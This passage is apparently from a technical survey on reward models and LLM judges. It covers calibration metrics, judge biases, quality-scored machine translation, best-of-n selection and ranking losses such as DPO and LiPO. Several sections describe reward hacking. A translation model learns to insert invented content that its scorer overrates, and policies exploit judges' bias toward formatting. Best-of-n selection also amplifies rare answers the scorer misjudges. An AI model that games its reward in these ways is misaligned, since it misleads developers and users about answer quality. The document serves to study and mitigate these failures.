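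Here N is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, conf_b is the average mark in that bin, and acc_b is the share of its predictions that turned out well. Suppose a scorer marks 50 answers 0.9 and 50 answers 0.6. People are satisfied with 35 of those marked 0.9 (70 per cent) and 25 of those marked 0.6 (50 per cent). The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

This scorer's ranking is useful because people are satisfied more often with the answers it scores higher, but it is badly calibrated because all its scores are too high. A developer could change every 0.9 to 0.7 and every 0.6 to 0.5, which would reduce the ECE to zero without changing the order.

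A scorer can also have a low ECE without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. People were satisfied with 60 of the 100 answers, so a scorer that marked every answer 0.6 would have an ECE of zero. *Know What You Don't Know* notes this weakness and describes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the mark and the outcome, where a satisfied person counts as 1 and a dissatisfied one as 0. Lower is better, and the Brier score is 0.255 for the original scorer, 0.240 for the constant one and 0.230 for the corrected one. It rewards a scorer both for telling answers apart and for giving marks that match how often people are satisfied.

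In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a language-model judge and a human rater ranked code similarly but disagreed about how much better the preferred versions were. They marked 20 pairs, each made up of source code that a decompiler had reconstructed from a compiled program and a version of it tidied by a language model. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.77, and both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 pairs. But the gap between the raw and tidied versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's marks as in the human's. The correlation alone would not have revealed this disagreement, though one rater and 20 pairs are too few to show which of the two was wrong about the raw code.

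*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests judges for both correlation and exact agreement with human marks. A judge that marks every answer one point lower than people do would have a perfect correlation but no exact agreement. A judge must first reach a correlation of at least 0.80. The researchers then measure exact agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. Human annotators averaged a kappa of 0.80 with one another, and the researchers call a judge human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of this human average.

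Most published calibration figures for reward models concern comparisons, such as whether responses given an 80 per cent chance of beating another win 80 per cent of the time. They don't measure how often people will be satisfied, because both responses may be bad. *RewardUQ* (2026) computes expected calibration error (ECE) for such predictions and counts every pair in both orders, so that the result doesn't depend on which response comes first. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends this to rankings. It compares the predicted probability of an order, either of all the items or of only the top few, with how often that order occurs.

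Calibration and accuracy often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares three models with 32 billion parameters on a public benchmark. The baseline was 70 per cent accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 27 per cent. Training it to predict a probability for each quality level raised accuracy to 81 per cent and reduced ECE to 11 per cent. A further training stage raised accuracy to 91 per cent and reduced ECE to 5 per cent.

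Developers can also correct a scorer after training. *WildReward* multiplies the gap between two scores by one constant, adds a second, and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function. The researchers fitted the two constants on half of a benchmark and measured an ECE below 3 per cent on the other half. Both halves contain the same kind of prompts, so the constants might not suit a different mix of requests.

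*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) proposes correcting judges that are too strict or use only part of the scale by matching the quantiles of their marks to those of human marks on a small set of answers. If the judge gives 9 or more to a tenth of the answers, and people give 4 or more to a tenth, the method maps the judge's 9 to a human 4. This mapping can correct the scale but not the ranking, because it never reverses the order of two answers.

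### Biases of language-model judges

Bias is a consistent preference for something other than quality. Soumik measured it in five judges using pairs of equally good answers, for which an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with a given feature, minus the share in which it chose the one without it. A judge that chose the formatted version of a text in 88 per cent of pairs and the plain version in 12 per cent would score 0.76.

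| Judge | Formatted over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Style had the largest effect on most of the model judges. Each pair of answers had the same content, once in plain text and once in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists. Readers might find formatted text easier to use, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. A policy trained with one of those four as its reward could get a higher reward by adding headings and bullet points to an otherwise unchanged answer.

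The preference for length varied more. The longer answers were padded to nearly three times the original length. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones, but its score of −0.12 over 50 pairs is a net difference of only six pairs. When the shorter answer was incomplete because it had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88 per cent of the time.

Position made almost no difference, with scores of 0.04 or less, although earlier studies had found that judges often favour the answer shown first. Soumik's test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie, so it may underestimate the effect on answers that differ but are hard to rank. Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark by Bellibatlu in which eight of nine judges tended to choose the answer labelled A whatever its content.

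Better prompting removes some of the error. Soumik had each judge reason step by step with the rubric, then judge again with the answers swapped. If the two verdicts differed, the result counted as a tie. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5 per cent. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and could have been due to chance. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have different biases.

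Researchers disagree most about self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers. A strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, so a high rate of such choices is weak evidence of bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold" score, which stands in for the answer's true quality, from the score the judge gives its own answer. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with the ratings other judges gave them. On one set of prompts the difference ranged from −38 to +90 per cent, so some judges rated their own answers lower than other judges did.

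Even when a gold mark shows that a judge's own answer is wrong, the judge may favour it simply because the question is hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one set of open-ended requests, Qwen 2.5 7B favoured its own inferior answers with a probability of 38 per cent, only 5 percentage points more than for the replacements. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference was 23 points. When the team reproduced four earlier studies with this control, about half of the reported cases of self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

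*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge it tested on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Removing the rubric did not weaken this bias, and revealing which model had written each answer reduced it slightly, so hiding names offers little protection. A judge can show the bias without recognising its own writing. If it has learned something false about a medicine, it may repeat the error in its answer and then mark the answer as correct.

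In training, a policy gains reward for any error it shares with its judge, so the cause of the error matters less than its effect. Using a judge from another developer should help, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies, including a 2026 study that used rubrics, in which judges favoured models of their own family.

### Machine translation

Translation researchers have used learned quality scorers the longest. Human raters evaluate translation systems every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). A quality estimation model scores a translation against its source sentence, without a reference translation. The main families are COMET, from Unbabel and its partners, and Google's MetricX. Both also include versions that use a reference. They are trained on human judgements, either overall ratings or annotations in which experts mark each error and its severity.

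*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such scores could improve translations without changing the translation model. Translation software usually searches for the output to which the model assigns the highest probability. The researchers instead generated up to 200 candidates and chose the one with the highest score from COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. They also tried a tuned combination of four quality scores and the translation model's probability. People then rated the results from 1 to 5.

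| Test | COMET: usual method | COMET: chosen by COMET-QE | People: usual method | People: chosen by COMET-QE | People: tuned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 0.580 | 0.601 | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 |
| English–Russian, large model | 0.536 | 0.621 | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 |
| English–German, small model | 0.303 | 0.407 | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90 |
| English–French, small model | 0.481 | 0.555 | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 |

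Choosing by COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score but lowered the human rating in all four tests, though the drop was almost zero in the small English–German test. Expert annotators found 80 critical errors in the English–Russian translations chosen this way, compared with 49 under the usual method. The tuned combination raised the human rating in every test, and the improvement was statistically significant for the small model. A mistranslation that one scorer overrates is less likely to be chosen when four other scorers also count.

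*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used quality estimation as the reward for training a translation model. The model produced eight candidate translations of each sentence, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one the quality scorer rated highest, repeating this many times. In three of four settings, the reward kept rising while translation quality, measured with a separate metric called BLEURT, eventually fell.

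The scorer had given high scores to some plainly wrong translations. For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, it gave a correct English translation 2.84, a German translation 4.58, and a version that added five invented pieces of advice about responsible drinking 5.60. Such errors were rare at first, but each time the scorer selected one, the model learned to make more of them.

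He and colleagues fixed this with two automatic checks, one on length and one on language. A translation that was much too long or too short, or in the wrong language, received a reward of minus infinity and could not be chosen. The effect was largest for a translation model trained on a small amount of Ukrainian, Czech and English data. Its average BLEURT score was 59.4 before feedback training, 41.4 after training with the plain reward, and 65.9 after training with the checks. Professional translators compared another model's translations before and after training with the checks. They judged the later translations better or equal in 92.5 per cent of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3 per cent from Chinese to English. Those figures include ties, so they show more clearly that the training did little harm than how much it helped.

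The checks catch only the errors that the researchers anticipated. They don't detect invented content in a fluent translation of the right length. Automatic language identification is also unreliable for languages with very little text.

In the failed training run, the reference-based version of COMET rose by 2.4 points even though BLEURT fell by 18. He and colleagues suggest that COMET and the scorer that supplied the reward both failed to detect translations in the wrong language. Most quality scorers and metrics learn from the same human judgements collected at WMT, so using one to check another is a weaker test than it appears.

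Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations of each sentence and used a single metric to select one. Some metrics scored each candidate on its own, while others compared it with the remaining candidates as if those were references. Selecting with MetricX cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66, and scores on several other neural metrics also improved. BLEU, an older measure that counts words and phrases shared with a reference, fell from 26.4 to 18.1. Raters who annotated 400 passages in each of six language pairs found no overall improvement over taking the most probable word at each step.

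Combining metrics worked better. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the researchers chose the candidate with the best average rank. With a suitable set of metrics, human raters found significantly fewer and less serious errors than with the simple method. Averaging ranks also avoids the calibration problem, because the metrics don't need to share a scale. The result for single metrics is less settled, since Kovacs and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred translations selected by a single metric.

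WMT's organisers now allow for this bias. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranks that year's entries with automatic metrics, but warns that the ranking may favour systems that used quality scores to select their output. The organisers made the human evaluation the official result. Entrants still use quality scores to select output. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidates in a round-robin vote. In assessing its own entry, the team reports that the system's choices follow human judgement much more closely than standard quality-aware decoding does.

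Human judgements of accuracy and fluency also have to be weighed against each other, because a translation can do well on one and badly on the other. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that WMT's standard way of testing metrics against human ratings favours those that put accuracy ahead of fluency. This gives CometKiwi, a COMET model that puts accuracy first, an advantage over a more balanced version of MetricX. Researchers who develop metrics to do well in the test will therefore tend to favour accuracy too, whether or not that suits the people who read the translations.

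## Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-n selection draws n independent responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest. In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) call this method simple but effective and contrast it with RLHF, which needs heavy computation to retrain the model.

Each extra response adds less than the one before. If response quality follows a bell curve and the reward model is perfect, the best of 16 responses is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general limit for n responses as √(2 ln n) standard deviations.

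### How far selection moves the output

The policy stays the same, but the user receives answers from a different distribution, in which high-scoring responses are more common. As in RLHF, researchers measure the distance between the two distributions by the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 4 this gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), and for n = 16 it gives 1.84 nats.

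The formula follows from placing all possible responses on a line from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best), spaced so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at position u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the highest of n draws, the average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

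*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that the policy never produces the same response twice. In the paper's counterexample, a policy has two possible responses, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the better response rises towards 1, which is only double its original value, so the KL divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, because repeats are rare, but it can be far too high for a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

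The same paper shows that the selected response beats a single ordinary response at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80 per cent for n = 4 and 94 per cent for n = 16. This is because each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score, and the selected response is the best of n of them. The calculation uses the same reward model to select the response and to determine the winner, so the figures don't measure how often people would prefer the selected response.

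### Errors at the top of the order

Selection needs only the order of the responses to one prompt, and many mistakes in that order are harmless. In the medicine example, two judges can each get one pair out of six wrong and return different responses. A judge that swaps C and D at the bottom still returns A, while one that swaps A and B returns B, which lowers the label of the returned response from 0.82 to 0.71.

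A bad answer does the most damage when the scorer ranks it first, and drawing more samples increases the damage. Suppose the policy produces answer A 20 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent, D 38 per cent and C, the dangerous answer, only 2 per cent, and the scorer ranks C first because of its pleasing tone, followed by A, B and D. C is then chosen whenever it appears, and the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

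| n | C returned (%) | A returned (%) | B or D returned (%) | Average true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 78.0 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 55.2 | 37.0 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 27.6 | 70.5 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 72.6 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 0.49 |

At n = 4, selection helps because A usually replaces B or D. By n = 64, a single random answer would be better for the user. The scorer's average score still rises at every step, so a developer who tracked only that score would think the answers kept improving.

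Best-of-n can return only responses the policy could already write. Whether it finds a rare exploit therefore depends on how often the policy produces that exploit and on n, the number of responses sampled, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. If the policy produced C once in a million responses, best-of-16 would almost never find it.

### Comparing answers two at a time

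Scoring 16 responses separately takes 16 calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes 120 calls, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders to cancel any position bias. A knockout tournament takes only 15, because each match eliminates one response. But each match requires processing two responses, so a knockout processes nearly twice as much response text as separate scoring.

PairRanker, part of a 2023 system called LLM-Blender, was an early model for picking the best of several answers. It read a prompt with two candidate answers and predicted which was better, and the system combined these predictions into a ranking.

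A knockout saves calls, but a single wrong result can eliminate the best response. If the judge picks the better response in 90 per cent of matches, the best of 16 has a 66 per cent chance of winning all four of its matches. Running each match three times and taking the majority raises this to 89 per cent and takes 45 calls, provided the judge's errors are independent.

Repeating the comparison doesn't help if the judge consistently prefers C to A. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Chen and colleagues of a shrinking upper bound on the failure rate of knockout and league selection. The proof assumes that the policy sometimes produces a correct answer and that the judge does better than chance at comparing correct answers with incorrect ones. A judge fooled by C violates the second assumption,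 so comparing answers in pairs doesn't fix a shared blind spot.

### Why more samples can make the result worse

The medicine example assumes a particular mistake. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general limit on how far the expected quality of best-of-n falls short of that of a better policy. Without constants and logarithms, it is

$$\text{shortfall}\;\lesssim\;\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

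Here C measures coverage and is small when the policy already produces good answers fairly often, and ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the policy's ordinary output. As n grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, while the second term rises because selection can make a response up to n times as likely. In the medicine example, best-of-16 made response C almost 14 times as likely. An error on a response that rare hardly affects the scorer's average accuracy, but it can determine which response the user sees.

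The best n balances the two terms and depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know. Huang and colleagues tested a very large n. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, when each of four reward models chose from 8,192 responses. GSM8K contains elementary school mathematics, MATH contains harder problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry. "Cautious" is the researchers' own selection method.

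| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: cautious | MMLU: best-of-n | MMLU: cautious | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

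With the weakest reward model, choosing from thousands of answers to GSM8K problems was worse than taking one at random, but the two largest reward models still gave substantial gains with that many answers.

Yano and colleagues explain why the same scorer can help at small n and harm at large n. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. With two responses, selection helps if a correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one. With thousands, the result depends on the extreme scores. If the incorrect answers have a lower average score but a wider spread, one of them will eventually come out on top. For bell-shaped scores with means μ and standard deviations σ, this happens at roughly

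$$n^{\star}=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{correct}}-\mu_{\text{incorrect}})^2}{2\,(\sigma_{\text{incorrect}}-\sigma_{\text{correct}})^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1, the turning point is about 23 responses when the standard deviations differ by 0.4, and about 260 when they differ by 0.3. The opposite can also happen, with selection hurting at first and helping later.

The researchers checked this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each pair. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. The reward models were among the top-ranked on RewardBench 2, so a high rank doesn't guarantee that a scorer will stay reliable as n grows, even though Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results. All the problems had answers that a program could check, so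 it is unclear whether the theory also describes open-ended requests.

### More cautious selection

One method gives each response a weight of max(0, s − λ), where s is its score and λ is a cut-off. Responses below the cut-off are never returned. The others are returned with probability proportional to their weight, so a very high score does not guarantee that a response is chosen. Huang and colleagues, who propose the method, prove that for a fixed degree of caution, quality never falls below a set level however large n becomes.

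The gains in the table are less impressive than this guarantee. Many of the differences from best-of-n are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because the researchers used its best setting for each test but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* reports that in those experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly beat the cautious method or matched it with fewer samples. It also proves that a well-chosen n is close to optimal when the aim is to win as many comparisons as possible, and developers usually evaluate open-ended answers by such comparisons.

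That paper proposes a simpler fix, picking at random from a top fraction of the responses. Suppose a developer uses the top quarter in the medicine example. In a large sample, that quarter consists of the 2 per cent of all responses that are C, the 20 per cent that are A, and another 3 per cent that are B. The user then receives C 8 per cent of the time, A 80 per cent and B 12 per cent. The average label is 0.77, and drawing more responses doesn't lower it. The developer still has to choose the fraction, and using the top tenth would return C 20 per cent of the time.

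Soft best-of-n selects each answer with probability proportional to exp(βs), where s is the answer's score. A very large β reproduces ordinary best-of-n, and β = 0 makes every answer equally likely. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that, for a selector of this type, the scorer's average overestimate of the returned answer approaches a fixed limit as n grows, whereas under best-of-n it keeps growing. Soft selection depends on the sizes of the scores, so it cannot be done from a ranking alone.

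The method's practical benefit appears modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into actions, with 75 candidates at a time. The better settings raised the safe completion rate by about 8 to 9 percentage points from 43.8 per cent, but a β of 0.5 lost most of that gain. No single β was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

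Yano and colleagues instead stop sampling early. After at least 32 responses, their program fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the correct answers, and estimates n★. It stops if the lower-scoring curve is wider and the sample has already reached n★. With a reward model that often failed at large n, this improved accuracy on the affected problems and saved computation. The method would fail if the scorer gave wrong answers higher scores on average, because the program would treat those answers as correct.

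### The cost of each answer

Best-of-16 generates and scores 16 responses for every answer a user receives. Generation takes 16 times as much computation, but the responses can be generated in parallel, so the wait need not be 16 times as long. The user still has to wait for the slowest response and for the scoring, and cannot watch the answer appear word by word.

Several methods reduce the number of samples needed. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting after each block of text, rather than after the whole response, generally gives a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples. Kanai and colleagues use the scores from one batch to adjust the model's internal values before it writes the next. Their method reached higher rewards than best-of-n with the same number of responses, but each batch has to wait for the previous one. A higher reward may not mean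 a better answer if the scorer is imperfect.

Another option is to generate responses one at a time and return the first whose score passes a threshold. If one response in 16 passes, this takes 16 draws on average. Beirami and colleagues calculate that this method raises the reward more than best-of-n for the same computation, but moves the output further from the policy. In this example it moves the output 2.77 nats, compared with at most 1.84 for best-of-16. The threshold is also hard to set, because scores from a standard reward model are not comparable across prompts.

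### Training on the selected answers

Developers can do the selection once, during training, by fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring of its n responses to each prompt. This is usually called rejection sampling. Beirami and colleagues cite Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, as an example. After training, the policy needs to generate only one response per prompt, which should resemble the best of n from the original policy.

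Repeating the cycle multiplies the selection pressure. If the policy learned to reproduce the selected answers exactly, two rounds of best-of-16 with the same scorer would equal one round of best-of-256. In the medicine example, C would go from 2 per cent of responses to 28 per cent after the first round and 99 per cent after the second. In practice, fine-tuning copies the selected answers less faithfully, but He and colleagues found that rare scoring errors in translation also became common after repeated selection. Developers who repeat the cycle therefore need to check the selected answers with something other than the scorer that chose them.

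Fine-tuning on only the best response also wastes information. With n = 16, the scorer ranks all the responses, but the policy trains on one of them and gets no signal about what made the other 15 worse.

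## Training a model directly on ranked lists

RLHF uses every score, unlike fine-tuning on the best response alone, but it needs a separate reward model and new responses sampled from the policy during training. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to a fixed set of comparisons with an ordinary loss function. Other researchers have since extended the idea to ranked lists. All these methods compute a response's score from the policy's probabilities, so the policy acts as its own ranking model.

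### The policy as its own ranking model

The derivation, which Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, summarise, starts from the RLHF objective. The weight of the KL penalty, written τ earlier, usually goes by the name β in this literature. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Each response keeps its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

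$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum covers every response the model could write. But it depends on the prompt alone, so, as Wu and colleagues note, it cancels in both the Bradley-Terry and the Plackett-Luce formulas, like the terms c(x) described earlier. For a policy π_θ in training, that leaves the score

$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

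The score is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less likely. A developer can use this score in any of the ranking losses described earlier, and fitting the scores to the ranking then changes the policy itself.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A in the medicine example and halved that of C. Their scores are 0.07 and −0.07, which gives A only a 53 per cent chance of being preferred. For a 73 per cent chance, A's probability relative to C's has to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Small changes to each token can produce this increase, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If A has 200 tokens, making each about 5 per cent more likely is enough.

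With the pairwise logistic loss, the result is DPO:

$$L=\log\left[1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(l|x)}{\pi_\theta(w|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every score is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The program computes the probabilities of both responses under both models and adjusts the policy to widen the gap between the scores. This doesn't require a reward model, although one may have labelled the data beforehand.

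Liu and colleagues showed that several other methods correspond to ranking losses in the same way.

| Ranking loss | Known in search as | Method for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | RankNet | DPO |
| Hinge | RankSVM | Normalised SLiC |
| Plackett-Luce likelihood | ListMLE | Listwise DPO, PRO |
| Softmax | ListNet | NCE |
| Pairwise logistic with swap weights | LambdaRank | LiPO-λ |

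The original SLiC, from 2023, used the policy's probabilities without dividing them by the reference policy's, and kept the policy close to its starting point with a separate term. The normalised version uses the log ratio of the two and drops that term. RRHF, also from 2023, is similar to SLiC. It starts from a list that a reward model has ranked, but applies a hinge-type loss to each pair independently.

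Rafailov and colleagues sketched listwise DPO but did not test it. PRO (2024) studied the Plackett-Luce loss more fully. Liu and colleagues treat listwise DPO and PRO as equivalent, but Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, point out that the two compute their scores differently. De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive DPO as the two-item case of a Plackett-Luce model over ranked attempts by an agent.

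### Seven losses on the same lists

Liu and colleagues at Google ran the main controlled comparison of these losses. They fine-tuned a policy with 770 million parameters on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR data set) and replying helpfully in Anthropic's dialogue data (AnthropicHH). They also trained a ranking model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and the ranking model labelled them by comparing every pair. They then trained the policy on these lists with each of seven losses. The pairwise losses used every pair from a list, so they used the same responses as the listwise losses.

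The table shows how often the trained policy's response beat the reference text from the fine-tuning data, as judged separately by the ranking model that labelled the lists and by PaLM 2, a larger Google language model.

| Loss | TL;DR: ranking model (%) | TL;DR: PaLM 2 (%) | AnthropicHH: ranking model (%) | AnthropicHH: PaLM 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, squared error | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
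| Pointwise, logistic | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Softmax (NCE) | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| ListMLE (listwise DPO) | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LambdaRank (LiPO-λ) | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The pointwise losses did badly, probably because of how the score is defined. Squared error is lowest when each score equals its label, and all the labels lie between 0 and 1, so the loss rewards making every response more likely, including the worst. At the experiment's β of 0.05, matching a label of 0.37, like that of the dangerous answer C, makes a response about 1,600 times as likely as before training. The logistic version, which makes responses with labels below 0.5 less likely, did better.

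Liu and colleagues attribute the weak result for softmax to the type of label. The loss works well when a few items are relevant and the rest are not, as with clicks on search results. Eight responses from one policy tend to have similar labels, so the target shares are similar too.

Learning from the whole list did not help by itself, since ListMLE did no better than DPO trained on all pairs. LambdaRank came first in every column, but its lead was sometimes small. On TL;DR, it led DPO by 1.2 percentage points in the PaLM 2 evaluation, with overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals. On AnthropicHH it led by 3.1 points, and the intervals do not overlap.

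Human raters recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk preferred LambdaRank more clearly. They saw responses from three of the trained policies in random order, rated each from 1 to 5 and chose the best. Three raters judged each case.

| Task | DPO | Listwise DPO | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR: chosen as best | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| TL;DR: average rating | 3.63 | 3.67 | 3.80 |
| AnthropicHH: chosen as best | 20% | 20% | 27% |
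| AnthropicHH: average rating | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.72 |

The remaining cases had no single winner. The gap in ratings is much smaller than the gap in choices, which suggests that raters often preferred the LiPO-λ response by a narrow margin.

The researchers also varied the length of the lists on TL;DR. Most loss functions did better with more than two responses per prompt, but only LambdaRank kept improving reliably as the lists grew. Replacing either factor of its swap weight with a constant made the results worse. LambdaRank's advantage therefore seems to come from giving more weight to pairs that differ in quality and are far apart in the current order, especially near the top.

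The size of the policy mattered far more than the loss. Training an 11-billion-parameter policy with DPO, instead of a smaller one, raised the win rate as judged by PaLM 2 from 67.1 to 82.4 per cent on TL;DR and from 44.8 to 68.8 per cent on AnthropicHH. Replacing DPO with LambdaRank for the larger policy added only another 1.4 and 1.0 points.

The ranking model's scores are weak evidence of quality, because the same model labelled the training lists and picked which saved version of each policy to test. PaLM 2 and the human raters did not label the lists, but they too judged versions that the ranking model had picked.

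Another test used people's rankings of three responses, without a reward model. LambdaRank won 27.1 per cent of comparisons with the reference text, DPO 25.5 per cent and listwise DPO 23.5 per cent. The test had only 155 prompts, so LambdaRank's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

All the lists in these experiments were fixed before training began. As the policy changes, it may generate responses unlike those in the lists, and the losses give no feedback on the new ones.

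### Training on a smooth version of NDCG

LambdaRank improves DCG without computing its gradient. Zhao and colleagues instead developed ordinal preference optimisation (OPO), which trains on a smoothed version of NDCG. Sorting gives each response one position, whereas OPO gives it a share of every position, depending on the scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.9, sorting puts A first, but OPO's usual setting gives A 52 per cent of first place and B 48 per cent. A small change in either score changes these shares, so the smoothed NDCG has a gradient that can be used for training.

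Each response's shares across all positions must also add up to 1, or its gain counts too much or too little. A rescaling step ensures this. Without it, the win rate of a 500-million-parameter model fell from 64 to 57 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues compared eight ways of training on lists of eight responses, which a public reward model had labelled. For Mistral-7B, they averaged win rates over four tests against the version before preference training. DPO trained only on the best and worst response in each list, which Tang and Feng describe as common practice in academic studies, averaged 67.4 per cent. Comparing the best response with each of the others raised the average to 79.2 per cent. LambdaRank reached 80.7 per cent and OPO 80.9 per cent.

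Most of the improvement therefore came from using more of the responses, and the choice of loss added less than 2 points. The paper reports no confidence intervals for these averages, so the difference of 0.1 between OPO and LambdaRank means little.

A closer approximation to NDCG made the policy worse. Like NDCG itself, a close approximation has long flat stretches that provide no gradient. Zhao and colleagues add that the stepwise measure forces the policy to separate good responses of nearly equal quality, which can make some of them less likely. NDCG seems useful here as a rough guide to which responses matter most, but maximising it exactly is a poor goal for training.

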